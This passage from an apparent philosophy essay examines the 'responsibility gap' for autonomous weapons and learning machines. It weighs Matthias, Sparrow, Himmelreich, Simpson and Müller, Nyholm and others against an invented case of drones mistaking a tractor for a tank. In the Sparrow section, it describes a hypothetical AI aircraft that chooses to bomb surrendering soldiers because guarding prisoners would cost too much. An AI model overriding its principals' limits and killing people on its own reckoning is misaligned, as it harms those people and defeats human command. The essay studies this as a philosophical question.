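1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.
2. When a machine changes its own rules during use, its manufacturer and operator can neither predict nor control some of what it does.
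3. Nobody else has enough control over those actions either.
4. Therefore nobody can fairly answer for them.

The second premise is most convincing for machines that learn by trial and error while they work, since they have to make mistakes to improve. Matthias gives the example of an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually perform well, but not that it will avoid this delay. The premise fits the brigade's drones less well if their developer froze the software before delivery. Engineers still can't directly read what a neural network has learned, but they can test a frozen one and expect the results to stay valid.

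One could object that the manufacturer knew the lift would sometimes make mistakes. Matthias answers in a footnote that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running within 1% of their best performance, is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but the brigade's commander decided to launch based on a statistic of this kind. People often blame someone for taking a bad risk even if that person didn't know who would get hurt, and several replies to Matthias build on this.

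Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the conclusion about law too strong. The law can make a manufacturer pay even if nobody was careless, as the EU's product liability rules do, but this doesn't affect the moral argument.

### Sparrow on weapons that choose

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no targeting error. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow's argument can be set out like this:

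1. A way of fighting is just only if someone can normally answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for the bombing if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it made choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer for it, because the commander's orders did not determine what the weapon chose.
4. The weapon cannot answer for it, because punishment requires suffering and the weapon cannot suffer.
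5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
6. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise as a minimal form of respect for an enemy. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know why they died and who is responsible. Accidents for which nobody is responsible happen in war, but Sparrow objects to weapons whose nature makes such deaths typical.

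Together, the third and fourth premises place the weapon between a tool and a person. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who makes real choices that an officer does not control but is too young to bear full responsibility for them. Sparrow thinks machines could easily become independent enough to reach this intermediate status, but finds it hard to imagine them becoming full moral agents. An army could hold the commander responsible anyway, but this would sometimes mean punishing a commander unfairly.

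This argument does not apply to the brigade's drones. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that people cannot always predict its actions, using it may be like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. The third premise applies only to a weapon that acts on something like its own beliefs and values, and software that mistakes a tractor for a tank has no such reasons for attacking it. By Sparrow's reasoning, the commander in the honest-report case is responsible for the driver's death, though that does not show that the commander did anything wrong.

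Sparrow doubts that requiring human approval would avoid the problem for long. He argues that armies that wait for approval would lose to faster ones. A pilot may also rely completely on an AI that marks aircraft as friend or foe. If the AI is wrong, there is still a question of who is responsible for the information behind the pilot's decision.

### The commander's control over risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) rejects the premise that the commander lacked control. He defines a commander as controlling an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would occur if the commander gave a certain order and would not occur otherwise. A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound therefore controls whether the bombing happens. A commander who tells a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets does not control whether it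 hits a particular target, because in a similar situation it might have picked another. But this commander does control a "probabilistic outcome", namely that the weapon may hit something.

What the brigade's commander controlled depends on the software's error rate. At the earlier rate of 1%, an order to attack everything the software flagged made a mistaken attack virtually certain, so the commander controlled whether one happened, though not which vehicle the drones hit. If the rate were one in 100,000, the same order would lead to a mistaken attack in only about one of every 100 similar situations, and the commander would control only whether to take that risk.

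Himmelreich's formulation is weaker than this. In it, the probabilistic outcome is that either some targets are bombed or none are. Once the commander has launched the weapon, one of these must be true, so controlling this outcome amounts to controlling the launch. Himmelreich also compares the commander to a killer who starts a machine that randomly kills one of two victims. The killer's responsibility is much easier to accept, because somebody is certain to die.

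Himmelreich's mountain rescue is a better comparison. The head of a rescue team orders a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. Even if the decision was reasonable, the head must explain it and may owe the families an apology. Himmelreich calls this being answerable, and leaves open when a commander is also blameworthy. In the honest-report case, the commander likewise owes the driver's family an explanation of why a 1% risk seemed acceptable. Whether the commander deserves blame depends on how good that explanation is.

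### When a death may be nobody's fault

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) try to work out which risks are acceptable. They first reject Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a dangerous task to someone who is only nearly competent is negligent, and giving it to a nearly competent machine would be too.

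They also deny that someone must be to blame for every wrongful death, and use the example of a bridge collapse to explain why. If a bridge marked for 5 tons collapses because a driver takes a 7-ton truck over it, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and the inspecting official probably is too. But if the bridge met a reasonable standard and is brought down by the kind of rain expected once in 300 years, nobody is responsible. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level.

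A weapon's tolerance level must keep the risk to civilians lower than it would be if an all-human force did the fighting, and as low as technology allows. The concern is that an army could unfairly protect its own soldiers by shifting danger onto the other side's civilians. A comparison of policies for a population of 20 million, adapted from one by the philosopher James Lenman, tests this concern.

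| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Reduce the risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Reduce most people's risk by raising that of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Reduce the risk unequally | None for 10 million; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

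Raising the risk for a million people is objectionable even though it saves 29 lives compared with doing nothing, because those people become five times as likely to die for the benefit of others. Lowering everyone's risk by unequal amounts seems acceptable, since everyone is safer than before. Simpson and Müller argue that a sufficiently reliable weapon is like the unequal reduction, because its owner's soldiers face no risk and civilians face less than they would from human soldiers.

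Suppose an attack by crewed aircraft would have had a 5% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. The drones in the honest-report case, with a 1% chance, then easily satisfy the first condition but might still fail the second. If the brigade had a working radio link and a person could have caught nine in ten mistakes before the drones dived, the risk could have been 0.1%. Someone would then be to blame for setting the standard too low, even though the drones met it.

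If the drones pass both tests, Simpson and Müller accept that the driver's death may be nobody's fault. They call this a blameworthiness gap and distinguish it from a gap in responsibility. A company that sells a malaria drug knowing it will make a few patients hallucinate may owe those patients compensation without being to blame for selling it. An army could similarly owe the driver's family compensation.

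The comparison with human soldiers assumes that the army would have attacked anyway. If sending pilots was too dangerous and the brigade would otherwise have let the tanks go, the drones raised the local farmers' risk from zero. Simpson and Müller admit that weapons like these may make governments too ready to go to war, but they treat that as a separate objection. More frequent attacks could also violate their first condition, however safe each attack is.

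### Acting with a machine, and signing for it

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that a military robot does not act alone. Officers set its goals and stop using it if they dislike the results, and engineers update it. Nyholm compares this to an adult and a child who rob a bank together on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible. A true responsibility gap would arise if a robot appeared on the battlefield out of nowhere.

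To decide which people are most responsible, Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the robot, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands roughly how it works. In the brigade's case, the operators could perhaps stop the drones, the drones served the commander's aims, and the developer's engineers understood the software best. De Jong (2019) replies in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* that worries about gaps remain justified when the people involved have no obvious shared project. Members of an army share a project more than a car's owner and manufacturer do, but the army's suppliers may only want to fulfil a contract.

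Other philosophers disagree about whether people collaborate with these machines at all. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that people supervise the machines but thinks they use them as instruments rather than acting with them. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, instead treat agency in therapy as something that people and machines produce jointly. Their account may describe a clinic well, but it is risky in a military inquiry, where an officer could use it to pass part of the blame to a machine that cannot bear any.

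All these accounts help an investigator decide whom to question, but none shows that the person at the centre did something wrong. The adult in Nyholm's example intended to rob a bank, while the brigade's commander intended to destroy tanks and had good evidence that the drones would do so.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that it is unfair to blame the programmers and meaningless to blame the weapon. They propose that a president or general could sign a "blank check" as a condition of office, accepting in advance the blame and punishment for whatever the weapons did. A ship's captain already accepts blame for the crew's conduct, even without having caused it. They argue that informed consent separates this arrangement from scapegoating.

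The proposal would give a leader a strong reason to test the weapons, and if nobody would sign, the army should not deploy them. However, consent seems better suited to creating a debt than guilt. A parent who guarantees a daughter's loan must pay if she defaults, but the daughter is still the one who defaulted. A general who had signed for the brigade's drones could likewise owe the family an apology, compensation and perhaps a resignation. It would still be unjust to imprison that general for a mistake that nobody could have prevented, just as it would be to imprison a volunteer for someone else's murder.

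### Adapting ordinary blame

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that there is a responsibility gap. As Danaher (2022) summarises the reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, if responsibility for the harm can be traced to people, they can answer for it. If it cannot, and the machine isn't a fit subject for blame either, the demand that someone answer was mistaken. Tigard adds that existing practices can adapt, and that people can take measures against designers, programmers or users afterwards, or try to improve how the technology behaves.

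This works well for the Mars vehicle but is less satisfying in the farm driver's case, because a person decided to launch the drones. A family is right to demand an explanation of the launch, even though it may be mistaken in demanding someone to blame.

*Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) raises a different objection, that neural networks are too opaque for ordinary measures to work as Tigard expects. It is unclear how to ensure that a sanction against a developer corresponds to harm the network actually caused. Fixing a network after it fails also does not stop developers from releasing unsafe products. Tigard points out that adults often cannot give adequate reasons for their decisions either, but a network, unlike an adult, can be copied and sold thousands of times.

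The paper's title refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a goddess creates a zygote knowing that the person it becomes will perform a particular act thirty years later. Developers also create something that acts later, but usually without knowing what it will do. The comparison therefore better supports blaming a developer for releasing a poorly tested network than blaming one for a particular error.

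In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) agree with Tigard that gaps in knowledge and control cannot be the whole problem. People often act without fully knowing or controlling what they are doing, and others hold them responsible anyway. Vallor and Vierkant think this practice is justified because it helps people become more responsible. Blaming a careless driver makes sense partly because the driver may drive better afterwards. Their account suggests a reason to question even the commander in the honest-report case, since commanders who expect questions will read the next report more carefully. The account gives less reason to punish someone who has nothing to correct.

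The table shows which premises each critic rejects. The last column applies their views to the honest-report case, which they did not discuss.

| Critic | Premise rejected | Who is to blame for the driver's death |
|---|---|---|
| Himmelreich | That the commander lacked control (Matthias's 2, Sparrow's 3) | The commander must answer for taking the risk; blame is left open |
| Simpson and Müller | That someone must be responsible for every such death, and that commanders cannot be (Sparrow's 1 and 3) | Nobody, if the risk was lower than with human soldiers and as low as possible |
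| Nyholm | That the machine's choice separates people from the result (Sparrow's 2 and 3) | Some of the people directing the drones, if anyone did wrong |
| Champagne and Tonkens | That responsibility needs control, and that no candidates remain (Matthias's 1, Sparrow's 5) | Whoever signed in advance |
| Tigard | That the lack of a fit subject for blame leaves something missing (Sparrow's 1) | People whose conduct explains the death, or nobody |
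| Vallor and Vierkant | That responsibility always needs full knowledge and control (Matthias's 1) | Possibly people who would learn from being questioned |

Simpson and Müller give the most convincing answer for the honest-report case, because they explain what would have to be true for nobody to be at fault. An army that wants to use their answer still has to show what the alternatives were and why it could not make the drones safer.

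### Gaps that may remain

People who suffer a serious wrong usually want to see a culpable person punished, but a robot can cause the same suffering without anyone being culpable. In 2016 Danaher called this a retribution gap. The gap is partly psychological, so people may still want to punish someone even after a philosopher proves that nobody deserves blame. One danger is that the public will accept a scapegoat.

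By 2022, Danaher was arguing that some responsibility gaps can be welcome. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option involves a serious moral loss, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Leaving such a choice to a machine might spare the doctor lasting guilt. This is much less attractive in war, where sparing a commander that guilt may also make the next attack easier to order.

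The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem into four gaps. The examples from the brigade are invented.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can legitimately blame for the harm | Everyone in the brigade took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | The operators cannot tell the family why the drone took a tractor for a tank |
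| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to citizens | The army cannot tell parliament how it chose the acceptable error rate |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and motivated to carry them out | An engineer never learns that the drones will fly over farms |

These gaps call for different remedies. Better logs and software that people can interpret would help with both kinds of accountability, while training and clear duties would help with active responsibility. None of these remedies would make an innocent commander guilty, nor should they. Closing the culpability gap may matter least, as long as the army has dealt with the other three. An army's claim that nobody was to blame is more believable if the army can also show who decided what.

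Vallor and Vierkant also identify a vulnerability gap. When people hold each other responsible, both sides can get hurt. The commander can feel shame and lose the trust of colleagues, and the family can suffer again if it gets no answer. A drone can't be hurt in comparable ways, so it can't take part in this relationship, however well its engineers explain its behaviour.

### The moral crumple zone

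An inquiry can also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but because of automation they had little practice in flying by hand at that height, and they suddenly had to do so without reliable speed readings. In another case, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators thought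 a stuck valve had closed, partly because a light on the panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent, not that it had closed.

The operators' actions contributed to the accident in both cases, so an investigator should not excuse every operator. The investigator should ask what a well-trained person could have done with the same screen in the same time. If the brigade's operators had approved the attack on the farm vehicle after looking at a blurred image for eight seconds, and most trained operators would have done the same, whoever designed the procedure would be mainly at fault. An operator who approved it without looking would deserve some of the blame.

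A responsibility gap and a crumple zone can arise from the same accident. When nobody seems to be at fault, an army under public pressure has a reason to blame the person whose name is in the log. The blank check that Champagne and Tonkens propose would counter this by assigning responsibility to a senior official before anything goes wrong. They would also let frontline soldiers state formally whether they accept any share of that responsibility.

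Senior officers can also misuse the technology to excuse their own decisions. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use these systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgment. The fear of losing to a faster enemy if they hesitate adds to the temptation. A commander who says "the system recommended it" may be telling the truth, but that does not explain why the commander accepted the recommendation.

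### Blaming and punishing the machine

Sparrow's premise that a weapon cannot answer for its actions depends on a demanding account of punishment. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, damage it or destroy it, but Sparrow would count none of these as punishment unless the robot suffered. The suffering would have to matter enough that anyone who punished the wrong robot by mistake would owe it compensation. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

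If a machine did meet Sparrow's standard, armies would lose much of their reason for building it. They want robots partly so that they can fight without losing soldiers, but destroying a robot whose suffering mattered that much would be the death of a soldier.

Nyholm's test for a responsible agent is instead whether it can understand criticism of its conduct and defend or change that conduct in response. In 2017 Nyholm could point out that a self-driving car cannot discuss its reasons. Today's language-model agents can defend what they did in writing, concede an error and act differently on the next attempt. They pass the outward part of the test, but whether they understand the criticism is disputed. A system that responds well to reasons but cannot suffer could conceivably pass Nyholm's test and fail Sparrow's.

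*On the moral responsibility of military robots* (Hellström, 2012) introduces "autonomous power", meaning the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions that a machine can perform on its own. People may be more inclined to blame machines that have more of it, but this prediction about people's attitudes doesn't show that the machines deserve blame. Blaming a Harpy would be as pointless as blaming a rifle, even though the Harpy has more autonomous power.

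Punishment can aim to prevent further harm or to exact retribution. To prevent another attack on a tractor, the army can ground the drones and the developer can retrain the software, whether or not anyone calls this punishment. Threats are unnecessary when engineers can change the software directly. If the aim is retribution, destroying one drone does little, especially since the drone that killed the driver has already destroyed itself and its copies have not attacked anyone.

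Philosophers and lawmakers have also considered treating AI systems somewhat like companies. According to Danaher, Christian List has argued that it may be plausible to treat some AI systems like group agents and give them a form of moral and legal responsibility. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons".

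Champagne and Tonkens point out that fining a company works because its owners and employees lose money. A drone has no shareholders of its own, which limits the comparison with companies. Legal personhood could still help a victim if the law required each system to carry insurance, since the family could then claim without first working out which engineer or officer was at fault. But a law could require the developer or the army to buy the same insurance without making the drone a person. Personhood could also make things worse if a developer could register each drone as a separate legal person with $10,000 in its account, because the driver's family might win its case against the drone and collect only $10,000.

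### Experiments on blame

Some people blame machines. In 1995 the computer scientist Batya Friedman reported on interviews with 29 American computer science students about computer errors. Most (83%) attributed some form of agency to computers, such as making decisions or having intentions, and 21% (only about six students) consistently held computers morally responsible. The students had never used anything like today's AI. *Who Is to Blame?* (2021), which examines whether a virtual agent's appearance affects how people assign responsibility, cites Alexander Serenko's finding that users gave an agent more of the responsibility when it seemed more autonomous.

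In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz reported three surveys about a military dilemma. A human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone had to either fire a missile at a terrorist compound and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. About 72% of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, but only 51% were about the drone. More than 80% of those who did judge thought that the pilot or machine should fire. They assigned blame to people and machines differently, apparently because they saw the pilot more than the machines as part of a chain of command that could justify the decision. Nearly half of those asked about the drone rejected the question, so the surveys provide little evidence of what those people would do on a jury.

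Another experiment gives some support to Elish's worry. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described fatal crashes in which a person and a car's software shared control. When only one of them made a mistake, respondents mainly blamed that one. When both did, respondents blamed the software less, and the driver got more of the blame. If jurors reacted to weapons in the same way, an operator who approved a false detection could take blame that belonged to the developer.

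None of these experiments asked people to divide blame among a weapon, its operator, its commander and its developer. A useful experiment would vary what each person knew about the error rate. It could then test whether respondents blame a commander who ignored a warning more than one who received a false report, as they should, and whether they still blame an operator who had no way to refuse.

Even a perfect survey could not settle who deserves blame. If respondents blamed a robot more when it had a face, a weapon's manufacturer could reduce its share of the blame by painting eyes on the casing, but it would be no less guilty. Surveys are more useful for predicting mistakes in how people assign blame. If most people would blame the brigade's operators in the honest-report case, the army should expect pressure to discipline them and publish the error rates and the reasons for the launch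 before that pressure starts.
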